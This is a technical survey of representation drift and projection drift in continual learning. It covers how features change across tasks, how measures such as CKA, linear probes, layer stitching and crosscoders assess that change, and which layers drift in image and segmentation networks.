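# Representation drift and projection drift in continual learning

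## What it means for learned features to drift

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, with little or no access to the earlier data. A neural network's accuracy on old material often collapses as it learns new material. The network converts each input into a set of internal numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Training on a new task changes the features it computes for old inputs, and this change is called representation drift. Drift sometimes explains the collapse in accuracy, but features can also change a lot while the network still answers the old questions correctly.

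### One photograph, two tasks

Studies of drift usually split a network just before its last layer. All the earlier layers together form the feature extractor, which turns an image into a feature vector z, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer is the output layer. In its usual linear form it holds a weight vector Aᵢ and a constant bᵢ for every class i, and gives that class the score

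oᵢ = ⟨z, Aᵢ⟩ + bᵢ = ‖z‖ · ‖Aᵢ‖ · cos(angle between z and Aᵢ) + bᵢ.

The class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

Suppose a network first learns to tell pianos from guitars, using feature vectors of only two numbers and no bias terms. One photograph of a piano has the feature vector (2, 0.5). The weight vector for "piano" is (1, 0) and the one for "guitar" is (0, 1), so the photograph scores 2 as a piano and 0.5 as a guitar. The network then trains on saxophones and violins. The two old weight vectors stay fixed, but the feature extractor keeps changing because the new instruments require features that the old ones did not, and nothing in the new training objective refers to the piano. The updated extractor gives the same photograph the feature vector (0.6, 1.9), so it now scores higher as a guitar than as a piano.

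Some movements of the feature vector leave old decisions unchanged. The choice between the two old classes depends only on the difference between their scores, and a displacement δ of the feature vector changes that difference by ⟨A_piano − A_guitar, δ⟩. A displacement of (1, 1) would have added one point to both scores, leaving the decision unchanged. The actual displacement, (−1.4, 1.4), subtracted 2.8 from a lead of 1.5, reversing the decision. Real feature vectors have far more dimensions, so they can move in many more directions without changing an old decision.

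Even a harmful displacement may preserve the old information. Suppose a typical guitar also moved, from (0.5, 2) to (1.9, 0.6). Pianos and guitars would then have swapped places, and swapping the output layer's two weight vectors would make it classify both correctly. Without that swap, the readout is misaligned, meaning that the features still contain the old information but the output layer no longer decodes it correctly. Realigning the readout repairs this. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes readout misalignment from a worse kind of change that later layers cannot repair, in which the internal codes for different concepts begin to overlap or fade.

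*Exemplar-free Continual Learning of Vision Transformers via Gated Class-Attention* (2022) shows misalignment in a real image network by plotting test images from the first task in two dimensions, once after training on that task and once after training on the next. Despite a regularisation term meant to limit the change, the classes had moved from their old positions, and the first task's classifier no longer lined up with them. Mapping the features back restored the match, so the classes had moved without merging. Plots of this type distort distances, so they serve only as illustration.

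### Settings and basic terms

How much harm a given feature drift does depends on what the network must decide at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) sorted the field's experiments by this criterion in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, and their classification is now standard.

- In task-incremental learning the network always knows which task it faces, as a musician knows whether the instrument at hand is a piano or a violin. It can therefore keep a separate output layer, or "head", for each task.
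- In domain-incremental learning the question stays the same while the inputs change: a car learns to drive in sunshine and later in snow, and nobody announces the weather.
- In class-incremental learning new classes keep arriving and the network must choose among all of them. After the two tasks above, it has to tell pianos, guitars, saxophones and violins apart.

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates all three scenarios with Split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits divided into five tasks of two digits each. The network may have to answer "zero or one?" with the task known (task-incremental), "even or odd?" with the task unknown (domain-incremental), or "which of the ten digits?" (class-incremental). The last is usually the hardest and is also the most sensitive to drift. In the task-incremental version, a piano's feature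 vector only has to stay on the correct side of the boundary with guitars. In the class-incremental version, it must also stay out of the region that violins now occupy, although the network never saw a piano and a violin in the same round of training.

Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on an earlier task. For example, a network that recognised pianos may mislabel most of them after brief training on saxophones. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that forgetting might not be severe, because the many small weight changes for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that the changes do not cancel out in this way, and called the result "catastrophic".

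In joint training, the network trains on all four instruments shuffled into one dataset. A network that forgets pianos when it learns the instruments one after another can usually learn all four this way, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting. This is why joint training is the usual upper reference for a continual learner. In replay, the designer approximates joint training by keeping a small store of piano and guitar photographs and mixing them into the later training.

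Plasticity is the ability to learn new tasks well. A network that stops changing after it learns to recognize pianos will still recognize them, but it will never learn to recognize saxophones. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that average accuracy can hide this problem, because a rigid model that scores 100% on the first task and 0% on the second has the same average as a model with the opposite scores. Much of the argument over drift concerns plasticity, since an extractor cannot learn new features without changing, and changes made for the new task usually also affect how it represents old inputs.

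### Projection drift and the other causes of failure

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, described the problem before it had a name. They observed that the output layer's weight vectors are decoupled from the extractor, so whenever the extractor changes, all of them must be updated too, or the outputs "will change uncontrollably". Their method classifies without those weights. It stores a few example images per class, averages their feature vectors into a class prototype, and assigns a new image to the nearest prototype. It recomputes the prototypes from the stored images with the current extractor, so they move whenever the features move. The method stores images instead of feature vectors because stored vectors would go out of date.

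Lesort, George and Rish (2021) introduced the term "projection drift" in *Continual Learning in Deep Networks*. They defined it as the change over time in the feature vector of a given observation, and listed it with two other reasons why an output layer fails on old classes.

One of these is a change in the output weights themselves. When training data contain only saxophones and violins, every update pushes the scores for those two classes up and the scores for the rest down. The weight vectors of the new classes grow as those of the old classes shrink, and by the score formula above, a class with a long enough vector gets the highest score whatever the picture shows. Lesort and colleagues found this imbalance on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, which they split into five tasks of two classes each. At the end of the sequence, the two most recent classes differed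 clearly from the others in both the length of their weight vectors and their constants.

The other is interference between classes. Guitars and violins look alike, so their feature vectors lie close together and their weight vectors may point the same way. A network trained on both classes together would learn to separate them. If it learns guitars first and violins later, it has no guitar examples to compare with the violins, and may confuse the two even if no old weight has changed.

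In ordinary training all three causes act together, so one cannot tell from a drop in accuracy how much each contributed. Lesort and colleagues therefore froze feature extractors pretrained on other images and trained only the output layer on the sequence of tasks. Each image then keeps the same feature vector, so any failure must come from the weights or from interference. The standard linear layer still did poorly when tasks introduced new classes, though it did much better when they introduced new images of known classes. With new classes, it helped to score without regard to the length of the weight vectors and to block updates to the vectors of absent classes. Severe forgetting can thus occur without drift, so observing that features move while accuracy falls does not establish that the drift caused the drop.

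To justify applying their results to networks that train in full, Lesort and colleagues wrote that projection drifts "may only lead to a deterioration of performance". They reasoned that an output layer that fails on fixed features will also fail on drifting ones, so testing with frozen features can at least rule out bad designs. This is generally true for an output layer that does not adapt. Training fitted the layer to the features where they were, so although drift may happen to move some images further from a class boundary, most drift makes the fit worse.

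The same work contains two reasons to doubt that a whole network is better off without drift. First, Lesort and colleagues dropped CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, from their continual experiments because the pre-trained extractor did not suit it; a frozen extractor cannot improve. Second, they suggested letting the extractor train through the entire sequence and then fitting a new output layer on a small stored sample, which would avoid the problems that projection drift creates. The sample can be small when the features are good. On Core50, a collection of 50 everyday objects filmed against different backgrounds, a linear layer on frozen features reached 69.0% accuracy with 1,000 training images and 76.3% with all of them.

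*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the wider claim. Si and Qin trained an image network on a series of tasks with replay, which leaves every weight free to move but keeps correcting the network on old examples. Accuracy on the first task stayed high while the features for that task moved further with each new task, so drift was compatible with good memory here. When they added a penalty that anchored those features, first-task accuracy hardly changed and accuracy on new tasks fell. The network was given the task's identity at test time, so the result may not carry over to class-incremental learning, and the penalty may have hampered training in ways unrelated to drift.

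### Several things called drift

Representation drift is any change in a network's activations for the same input between two points in training. It is the broadest term in use and applies to any layer. "Feature drift" is mostly a synonym. In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021) measured it over a single training step as the distance ‖f_t(x) − f_{t+1}(x)‖ between an image's feature vectors before and after the update, each scaled to a standard length. Summing these distances can overstate the drift over a whole task, because successive steps may partly undo one another. Projection drift is representation drift in the feature vector that the output layer takes as input.

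Semantic drift concerns averages. Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, defined it as the difference between a class's true mean feature vector now and the prototype stored when the network learned the class:

Δ = μ_now − μ_stored.

They proposed to estimate this gap and correct the prototype without keeping old images. The word "semantic" is slightly misleading, because the meaning of "piano" has not changed and only the stored average is out of date. Features can also move when semantic drift is zero. For example, if the features of half the piano images move left and the other half move right by the same amount, the average stays where it was.

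The word "feature" is ambiguous. In the work above, a feature vector is the list of all the numbers the extractor produces for one image. Masip and colleagues follow the usage of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. There, a feature is a single concept, such as curvature or yellowness, and its feature vector is the direction in activation space that encodes it. A "rotated feature" in this sense is a concept whose direction has turned, which shifts the activations of every image that contains the concept.

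Neuroscientists use "representational drift" in a narrower sense. They observed that animals' neurons changed their responses over days and weeks while behaviour stayed the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* cites as a landmark Driscoll and colleagues' recordings from mice that had already mastered a maze. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that also fits artificial networks, in which drift is a lasting change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on it. If performance rises or falls, the paper calls the change learning or forgetting. Si and Qin apply the same test to their replay results. Claims that drift is harmless can seem to conflict with claims that it causes forgetting, but drift in the narrow sense is harmless to current performance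 by definition, so it can be said to cause forgetting only in the broad sense.

Concept drift is a change in the process that generates the data, not in the model, as Cossu, Giannini and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026). Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, distinguish real concept drift from virtual drift. In real drift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when a viewer's mood alters which films count as good recommendations. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear but the old labels still hold, as when snow follows sunshine or violins follow guitars. A model should drop its old answer after a real drift because that answer is now wrong, but forgetting it after a virtual drift is a fault because it is still right.

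*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "representation-level concept drift", which is easily confused with representation drift. The term refers to a change in the pictures of a known class, as when kittens grow into cats, whereas representation drift is a change in the features a model computes for the same picture. The two are often linked, since a change in the data leads to new training, which then changes the features of old images. A single fixed photograph is enough to tell them apart. If two saved copies of a network give it different feature vectors, the model has drifted, whether or not the data has changed.

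## How drift is measured, and what each measure misses

Researchers measure how far a network has drifted by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, at chosen points in training and running the same inputs, called probe inputs, through each copy. They can then compare the activations in several ways, which may give completely different results for the same two checkpoints.

### How far the features moved

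The most direct measure is the distance ‖z′ − z‖ between an input's old feature vector z and its new one z′. The raw number means little, since a displacement of 2 is large for a vector of length 1 and small for one of length 100. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, therefore scales it by the old length and pools over all probe inputs:

r_F = √( Σ‖z′ − z‖² / Σ‖z‖² ).

The F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Pooling gives more weight to inputs with long feature vectors. If one image's vector has length 10, another's has length 1, and both move by 1, their relative drifts are 10% and 100%, but r_F is only 14%. A pooled figure can also obscure wide variation. In Wu's experiments on language models, the individual drifts behind one r_F of 26% had a median of 13% and a 95th percentile of 58%.

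For a single input, squared relative drift splits exactly into a part due to length and a part due to direction:

‖z′ − z‖² / ‖z‖² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c),

where ρ = ‖z′‖/‖z‖ is the ratio of the lengths and c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. To check this, expand the left side to ρ² − 2ρc + 1 and regroup. A vector that doubles in length without turning has ρ = 2 and c = 1, so its relative drift is 100%, all of it from the length term. A vector that turns by 90 degrees at constant length has a drift of √2, or 141%, all from the direction term. The difference matters to the output layer. If the layer has no constants, doubling z doubles every class score and leaves the winner the same, whereas a turn can change the winner. On Wu's main model, direction accounted for more than 96% of squared drift in every comparison.

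Many studies report only the cosine, c = ⟨z, z′⟩ / (‖z‖ · ‖z′‖), which does not measure changes in length. Si and Qin averaged it over the probe images for each pair of checkpoints, and reported total drift as 1 minus the mean cosine between the first and last checkpoints. For their recurrent networks, which process a signal over time, they used the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean. The result depended on which activations they put in the vector. Between the most distant checkpoints, the correlation was about 0.63 for the units' average activity over a trial but 0.43 for their time courses.

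### Two examples worked by hand

Suppose every piano has the feature vector (1, 0) and every guitar (−1, 0), and the output layer has the weight vectors (1, 0) for pianos and (−1, 0) for guitars, with no constants. New training then rotates the features by 180 degrees, which puts pianos at (−1, 0) and guitars at (1, 0). Each vector has moved by 2, so

r_F = √( (4 + 4) / (1 + 1) ) = 2, or 200%.

The lengths have not changed and the cosine is −1, so the split gives 0 + 2 · 1 · 2 = 4. The drift is the square root, again 2, which is the largest possible at constant length. The old output layer now classifies every piano as a guitar and vice versa, so its accuracy is 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the rotated features reaches 100%, because the classes are still as far apart as before.

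Now suppose pianos start at (1, 0.1) and guitars at (1, −0.1), with output weights (0, 1) and (0, −1). After new training, both classes sit at (1, 0). Each vector has moved by only 0.1, so

r_F = √( (0.01 + 0.01) / (1.01 + 1.01) ) ≈ 0.0995, or about 10%.

The cosine is 0.995. Yet pianos and guitars now have identical features, and no classifier of any kind can do better than guess.

The size of drift, the loss of information and the loss of accuracy are therefore three different quantities. Relative to their length, the representations of the rotated classes drifted twenty times as far as those of the merged classes, which barely moved. The old output layer misclassified every example from the rotated classes, even though their representations had lost no information. Merging removed all the information that distinguished the merged classes from each other.

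The merged classes' drift looks small partly because both classes started with the component (1, 0), which makes up nearly all of their vectors' length but doesn't distinguish them. If we subtract this component from every vector before measuring, the same movement counts as a drift of 100%. Many image networks produce features that are never negative, so their vectors tend to share a large component of this kind.

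The distance to the decision boundary connects the size of drift to accuracy. Let m be the lead of the correct class y over a rival class i. Wu shows that with a fixed output layer, the rival cannot catch up while the feature vector moves less than

d = m / ‖A_y − A_i‖.

For the rotated classes, the lead was 2 and the difference between the weight vectors had length 2, so d was 1 and the displacement of 2 was more than enough to cross the boundary. For the merged classes, d was 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. They moved exactly that distance, which produced a tie. A displacement longer than d can still be harmless if it runs parallel to the boundary.

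### Comparing the layout of the inputs

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the probe inputs lie relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing separately trained networks, whose neurons have no natural pairing. Put the old feature vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the new ones in the rows of Y, with one row per input, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

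CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F ).

CKA can also be computed by listing the dot products between the features of every pair of inputs, once with the old features and once with the new, and taking the cosine between the two lists. It is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used CKA to track forgetting in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, but printed the formula with both norms in the denominator squared, so identical features would not generally score 1 under it.

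CKA depends only on the layout of the features, so it does not change when all features rotate or reflect together, when the neurons change order, when every feature vector is scaled by the same factor, or when the whole set shifts. For example, CKA(X, cX) = 1 for any nonzero c, and CKA(X, XR) = 1 for any rotation R. CKA does change when some directions stretch more than others.

Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map would give the same value for all features with at least as many neurons as probe inputs, provided the inputs' feature vectors are linearly independent. Such a measure would also discard the relative scale of different directions, which they found to be consistent between networks. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks unlearn chosen data, treats CKA's invariances as a merit because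 incidental changes in scale don't count as real differences. Wu points out that these invariances are a drawback for a network with a fixed output layer, because rotating or scaling the features changes the layer's scores. The rotated pianos and guitars have a CKA of exactly 1, but the old output layer's accuracy on them is 0%.

CKA also misses the merger. It is undefined when the probe inputs are only pianos and guitars, because the new features are all zero after centring. Adding one input from a third class, drums, which stays at (−1, 0), gives a CKA above 0.9999 even though pianos and guitars have become identical. The large gap between drums and the other instruments dominates the score.

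It is just as easy to construct the opposite error, where CKA falls even though the classes are still as easy to separate. Take four inputs at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and let training shrink the first coordinate to ±1 and stretch the second to ±10. A linear classifier can still separate the inputs by either coordinate as well as before, but CKA falls to 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. Experiments support this too. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) changed CKA values at will with little effect on what the networks did. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), CKA fell as features shifted, although the classes stayed linearly separable.

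CKA is more useful alongside a direct measure of drift than alone. In Si and Qin's image networks, the layout of the first task's images, as measured by CKA, was much more stable than their individual feature vectors. That would be consistent with the images largely moving together, though CKA does not measure whether the classes remained separable.

### Whether the old information survives

A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen features, tests for information directly. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, trained one probe on the old checkpoint's features and a fresh one on the new checkpoint's features, both with the old task's data, and compared their test accuracies:

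ΔP = accuracy(C_old ∘ h_old) − accuracy(C_new ∘ h_new).

Here h is the feature extractor and C is the best linear classifier for it. They named this drop representation forgetting. Output forgetting is the drop in accuracy at the model's own output. For the rotated classes, representation forgetting is zero and output forgetting is 100 percentage points. For the merged classes, both are 50 points.

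They then repeated an experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues in which a ResNet, an image network, learned five classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other five. Its accuracy on the first five classes fell from 85% to 64%, but probe accuracy on its last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. The CKA for that block was 0.22, which alone might suggest an almost total loss. In a VGG, another type of network, probe accuracy fell slightly more, by 6.1 points, but CKA was 0.66. The CKA values came from the original experiment, so the match is not exact, but a given CKA clearly does not correspond to a given loss of information. In the ResNet's first two blocks, CKA was a little below 1 while probe accuracy rose by about a point, so a drop in CKA does not show whether the change helped or hurt.

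The ResNet's drop of 5.7 points matters more than it seems, because it erased about a quarter of the accuracy that the later blocks had added. Before the second task, a probe on the first block already scored 64%, and the later blocks added only about 22 points to that.

Probes need labelled data from the old task, which a continual learner usually no longer has, so a good probe score shows what a researcher could recover rather than what the model can do unaided. They detect only information that a linear classifier can use. They also test only the distinctions in their labels, so a probe that separates pianos from guitars cannot show whether pianos have merged with violins. Davari, Asadi and colleagues worked only in the task-incremental setting, where this last problem does not arise.

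Comparing a later probe score with an earlier output score is also a mistake. When the same researchers trained a network in a single pass over CIFAR-100, its output layer scored 18.6% on the first task just after learning it, while a probe scored 39.8% on that task nine tasks later. The output layer had presumably not had enough training to use the network's features well, so the difference is not evidence that memory improved.

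Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, proposed a measure that needs no labels. They start from the largest displacement of any old-task input, max ‖h_old(x) − h_new(x)‖, and then allow the best linear map T to bring the new features back towards the old ones:

D = min over T of max over x of ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖.

If D is close to zero, then T h_new(x) is close to h_old(x) for every input, so for any linear classifier C that worked on the old features, CT works on the new ones. For the rotated classes, a T that reverses both signs gives D = 0. For the merged classes, T can map the shared point (1, 0) to only one point. The best choice is to leave it at (1, 0), which is 0.1 from both old positions, so alignment does not help and D = 0.1.

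That example also shows that D must be small compared with the distance to the class boundary, since 0.1 was enough to destroy the distinction. A large D does not prove that useful information was lost either, because T must recover every old feature, including those irrelevant to the labels, and a single unusual input can set the maximum. Still, Kim and colleagues found that D and the probe drop rose together in their experiments. D is appealing mainly because it is easier to bound in a theorem than accuracy is.

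Linear regression gives an averaged version of the same idea. Kornblith and colleagues write it as

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F,

the share of variation in the old features that a linear function of the new ones can reproduce. Both R² and D register only what is missing, so a network pays no penalty for adding new features. Both can also look perfect for the wrong reason: with at least as many neurons as probe inputs, a linear map can usually match the old features exactly, whatever the new ones contain.

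### Whether the old network can still use the features

Layer stitching feeds the updated network's activations into the old network. In *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Kalb and Beyerer (2023) ran images through the first n layers of the updated network and passed the result to layer n + 1 of the old one. The measure is the combined network's score on the old task relative to the old network's original score.

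Kalb and Beyerer trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene, first in clear weather and then in one kind of difficult condition. After training on fog or snow, the network's earliest activations were almost useless when fed into the remaining layers of the old network. Joining the two networks slightly deeper raised the score considerably, but it fell again at still deeper layers. The updated layers in between had apparently undone part of the change, which a distance measured at the first layer could not have revealed.

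Stitching at the last join puts the old output layer on the new feature extractor, so the rotated classes score 0%. A low score therefore shows that the old and new layers are incompatible, but not that information was lost. The updated network may work well if its own later layers have adapted to the change.

Other researchers put a small trained layer at the join to allow for harmless changes such as rotation, but this makes high scores hard to interpret. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of one small ResNet to much earlier layers of another and still obtained high accuracy. They suspect that the trained layer produces activations that differ from those the second network normally receives but happen to yield similar answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports such activations, far outside the receiving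 network's usual range, and recommends training the layer to match activations directly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that even then, a good score reflects only what happens after the join, so two networks can still differ in which inputs they treat as equivalent before it.

### Following single concepts

A crosscoder breaks activations into separate concepts and follows each one across checkpoints. It is an additional network that trains on the activations of all the checkpoints at once. In the version Masip and colleagues used, a shared encoder turns the activations a_t(x) from every checkpoint t into one list of concept strengths, most of them zero for any given input. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the list:

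f(x) = g( Σ_t W_enc,t a_t(x) + b_enc )

a_t(x) ≈ W_dec,t f(x) + b_dec,t

Here g is a simple nonlinear function. Column i of W_dec,t is the direction φᵢ that encodes concept i at checkpoint t. If the column for "yellow" gets shorter from one checkpoint to the next, the concept is fading. If it turns towards another concept's column, the two are beginning to overlap. Masip and colleagues combine both effects in a concept's allocated capacity,

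Cᵢ = ⟨φᵢ, φᵢ⟩² / Σⱼ ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩².

This equals 1 if φᵢ is at right angles to every other concept. For two concepts of equal length at 60 degrees to each other, it is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Readout misalignment can be detected with the dot product of φᵢ and the output layer's weight vector, which measures how strongly that layer reads the concept. A fall in this number can come from either a turn or fading. The paper that uses this measure attributes the fall mainly to fading in its case study, an image network trained on CIFAR-10 in five tasks. Restoring the original readout recovered the first task's accuracy but helped the others only marginally.

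The concepts a crosscoder finds are approximations that depend on how it was trained. Two runs may find different concepts, or one run may split a concept that another keeps whole. The method also assumes that each concept has a single direction, but some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't. Masip and colleagues call their image-network results preliminary.

### Reference checkpoints and probe inputs

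All of these measures depend on which checkpoint is the reference. A measure of how much a model has forgotten of its third task should start from the checkpoint just after that task, because an earlier one would count learning the task as drift. Wu found that one update method moved general maths and code features least from the original model. But after a task was learned, this method moved that task's features as much as a rival method did, and forgetting tracked this later movement.

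How far a feature vector ends up from its reference position depends on the directions of the successive steps v₁, v₂ and so on:

‖v₁ + v₂ + …‖² = Σ‖vⱼ‖² + 2 Σ ⟨vₐ, v_b⟩,

where the last sum runs over every pair of different steps. With steps of equal size, the displacement grows in proportion to the number of tasks if all steps point the same way, and with its square root if they are at right angles. Opposing steps cancel.

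The choice of probe inputs can matter just as much. If the probe set contained only drums, the network that merged pianos and guitars would show no drift. The set also has to be large enough. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most forms of CKA gave stable results with ten images per class on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, but a form more sensitive to fine detail needed more. In text, measured drift also depends on the position probed. One of Wu's models had drifted by 97% at the end of a maths question but by only 50 to 63% within the reference answer.

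Drift is also harder to measure in robots, because what a robot sees depends on what it does. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) applies CKA to robot-control models using runs from the final checkpoint, because no common set of checkpoints had enough successful runs in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Choosing inputs this way could miss drift in situations the final model no longer handles.

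Activations can change even when the trained weights stay the same. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, rescales activations using running averages of recent training data, and these averages shift with each task. Si and Qin replaced it with a method that normalises each image separately, so that shifting averages would not distort their drift measurements.

### The measures compared

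Every measure here requires both the old and the new checkpoint, or stored activations from them.

| Measure | What it ignores | Data it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ‖z′ − z‖ and r_F | Whether the movement affects any decision; r_F also hides differences between inputs | Probe inputs, no labels | How far did the features move? |
| Length and direction split | Which way the vector turned | Probe inputs, no labels | Did the vectors change in length or in direction? |
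| Cosine similarity | Changes in length | Probe inputs, no labels | How much did the vectors turn? |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a shared shift; largely, changes in directions with little spread | Many varied probe inputs, no labels | Did the inputs keep their layout relative to one another? |
| Drop in linear-probe accuracy | Changes a new linear classifier can absorb; information it cannot read | Labelled training and test data from the old task | Can a new linear classifier still tell the old classes apart? |
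| Distance after best linear alignment, D | Invertible linear changes; newly added features | More old-task inputs than neurons, no labels | Can one linear map recover the old features? |
| Layer stitching without a trained layer | Whether the new network's later layers have adapted | Labelled test data from the old task | Can the old network's later layers use the new features? |
| Crosscoder | Anything its learned concepts do not capture | A large set of activations from every checkpoint, no labels | Which concepts faded, turned or began to overlap? |
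| Drop in output accuracy | Whether the cause lies in the features or the output layer | Labelled test data from the old task | Does the model still give the right answers? |

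## Experiments that track features through a task sequence

Researchers have used these measures to follow a network's features while it learns one task after another. Their findings largely agree on where the features change, which depends on how the tasks differ. The findings have differed on how much information about an old task the features lose when they change.

### Which layers change

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh and colleagues trained three common kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on two tasks in succession. One version used the two-part CIFAR-10 sequence described earlier, with a separate output layer for each task. In another, the network sorted CIFAR-100 images into the same broad categories in both tasks, such as aquatic mammals and vehicles, but the examples in each category changed. The aquatic mammals were dolphins in the first task and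 whales in the second, and the vehicles changed from bicycles to motorcycles.

They used CKA to compare the networks' features for the first task's images before and after training on the second task. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the values from the first block to the last were 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.78, 0.31 and 0.22, so the layout of the features changed mostly in the late layers. The other networks showed the same pattern, as did the version with new category members, although the late layers changed less in that version.

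A low CKA doesn't necessarily mean that the network lost anything, so after the second task, Ramasesh and colleagues also reset some stages of the network to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the last few stages raised first-task accuracy far more than resetting the same number of early ones. Evidently, the old late layers could still use the output of the new early layers. The experiment doesn't measure each layer's exact share of the forgetting, because a restored early layer still feeds late layers that have adapted to the second task.

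They also compared the directions along which activations vary most. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, three directions covered 80% of the variation in the final layer. If the columns of V and U hold the top k directions for two sets of activations, the overlap between the sets is

‖VᵀU‖²_F / k,

which is 1 when the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 when they are at right angles. After the second task, the late-layer features of first-task images overlapped more with those of second-task images than with their own former features. Ramasesh and colleagues called this the erasure of the first task's subspace.

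The loss Ramasesh and colleagues found was smaller than that name implies. Pianos and guitars can vary along the same three directions as saxophones and violins and still be easy to tell apart. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by fitting one linear classifier to the activations of all layers together. The ResNet's first-task accuracy had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, and the new classifier reached 75.9%. The DenseNet's had fallen from 86.9% to 47.5%, and its new classifier reached 80.2%. The same kind of classifier scored only 42.0% and 44.7% on untrained versions of the two networks, so the large number of activations doesn't explain the recovery. However, the classifier relied more on early layers after the second task than before it, so part of what it recovered came from layers that had hardly changed.

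Methods that reduce forgetting kept the late layers more similar to their old state, even when applied weakly. With replay, the late-layer features of the two tasks were closer to orthogonal, whereas with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, they continued to share directions.

Ramasesh and colleagues found no simple link between forgetting and the similarity of the tasks. A ResNet that had learned ten kinds of animal lost 8.9 points of accuracy after learning ten more animals and 18.3 after learning ten kinds of artefact, so the more similar task did less harm. When the first task mixed animals and artefacts, the more similar classes suffered slightly more, although these differences were about as large as the uncertainty in the measurements. To explain the pattern, they analysed a network whose features stay fixed during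 the second task. One training step then changes the score of an old image x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′),

where the sum runs over the new images x′, η is the step size, L is the loss and Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the two images' features. If old and new features are at right angles, Θ is zero and nothing changes. If the new task is the same as the old one, the updates are large but harmless. Forgetting should therefore be worst in between. It was worst when they blended the two tasks' images and labels so that the second training set was 10 to 20% old material. The model has no drift in it at all, so it accounts for the effect of similarity through the output weights alone.

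### When early layers change most

Semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, allows a useful comparison because the same researchers applied the same test to two kinds of task sequence. In *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb and Beyerer (2022) trained a small network called ERFNet on 15 PascalVOC object classes and then on five more. They used layer stitching without a trained stitching layer. To score the results, they divided the overlap between each class's predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover, then averaged over classes.

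The first five layers stayed stable under every training method, and the layers nearest the output drifted most. Deep in the encoder, the part of the network that extracts features, stitching kept about 30% of the old network's score after plain training and about 90% after training with EWC or a similar penalty called MAS. Yet the complete EWC network scored 28.1 on the old classes, against 55.7 for joint training, so most of the shortfall came from later layers.

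Kalb and Beyerer used stitched networks to locate the forgetting. When they joined the MAS network to the old one after layer 17, the combination still recognised people, but when they joined the two one layer later, it labelled people as background. The second task's labels mark only the five new classes, so people in the new photographs count as background. Kalb and Beyerer then switched to a loss that accepts either "background" or any old class for such pixels. The sudden change after layer 17 vanished, and EWC's score on the old classes rose to 48.2. The features for people had therefore survived, but training on the new labels had taught the last layers to classify them as background.

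The encoders still fell short of joint training. Kalb and Beyerer froze them and retrained the layers after them on all 20 classes. This raised the score over all classes from 9.0 to 27.9 after plain training and from 23.8 to 35.1 after training with EWC, but joint training reached 54.6. The retrained networks confused buses with trains and cows with sheep, pairs that the original network had never learned together. Some of the gap to joint training is therefore due to interference between classes rather than forgetting.

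In the 2023 street-scene study whose stitching results are described above, Kalb and Beyerer found the reverse pattern when the weather changed: the earliest layers drifted most. The network initially scored 72.0 on clear-weather scenes, but only 38.8 after training on rain and 45.9 after training on night scenes. Before that training, it had performed worst on night scenes and much better on rain, so a larger visible difference between conditions did not cause more forgetting.

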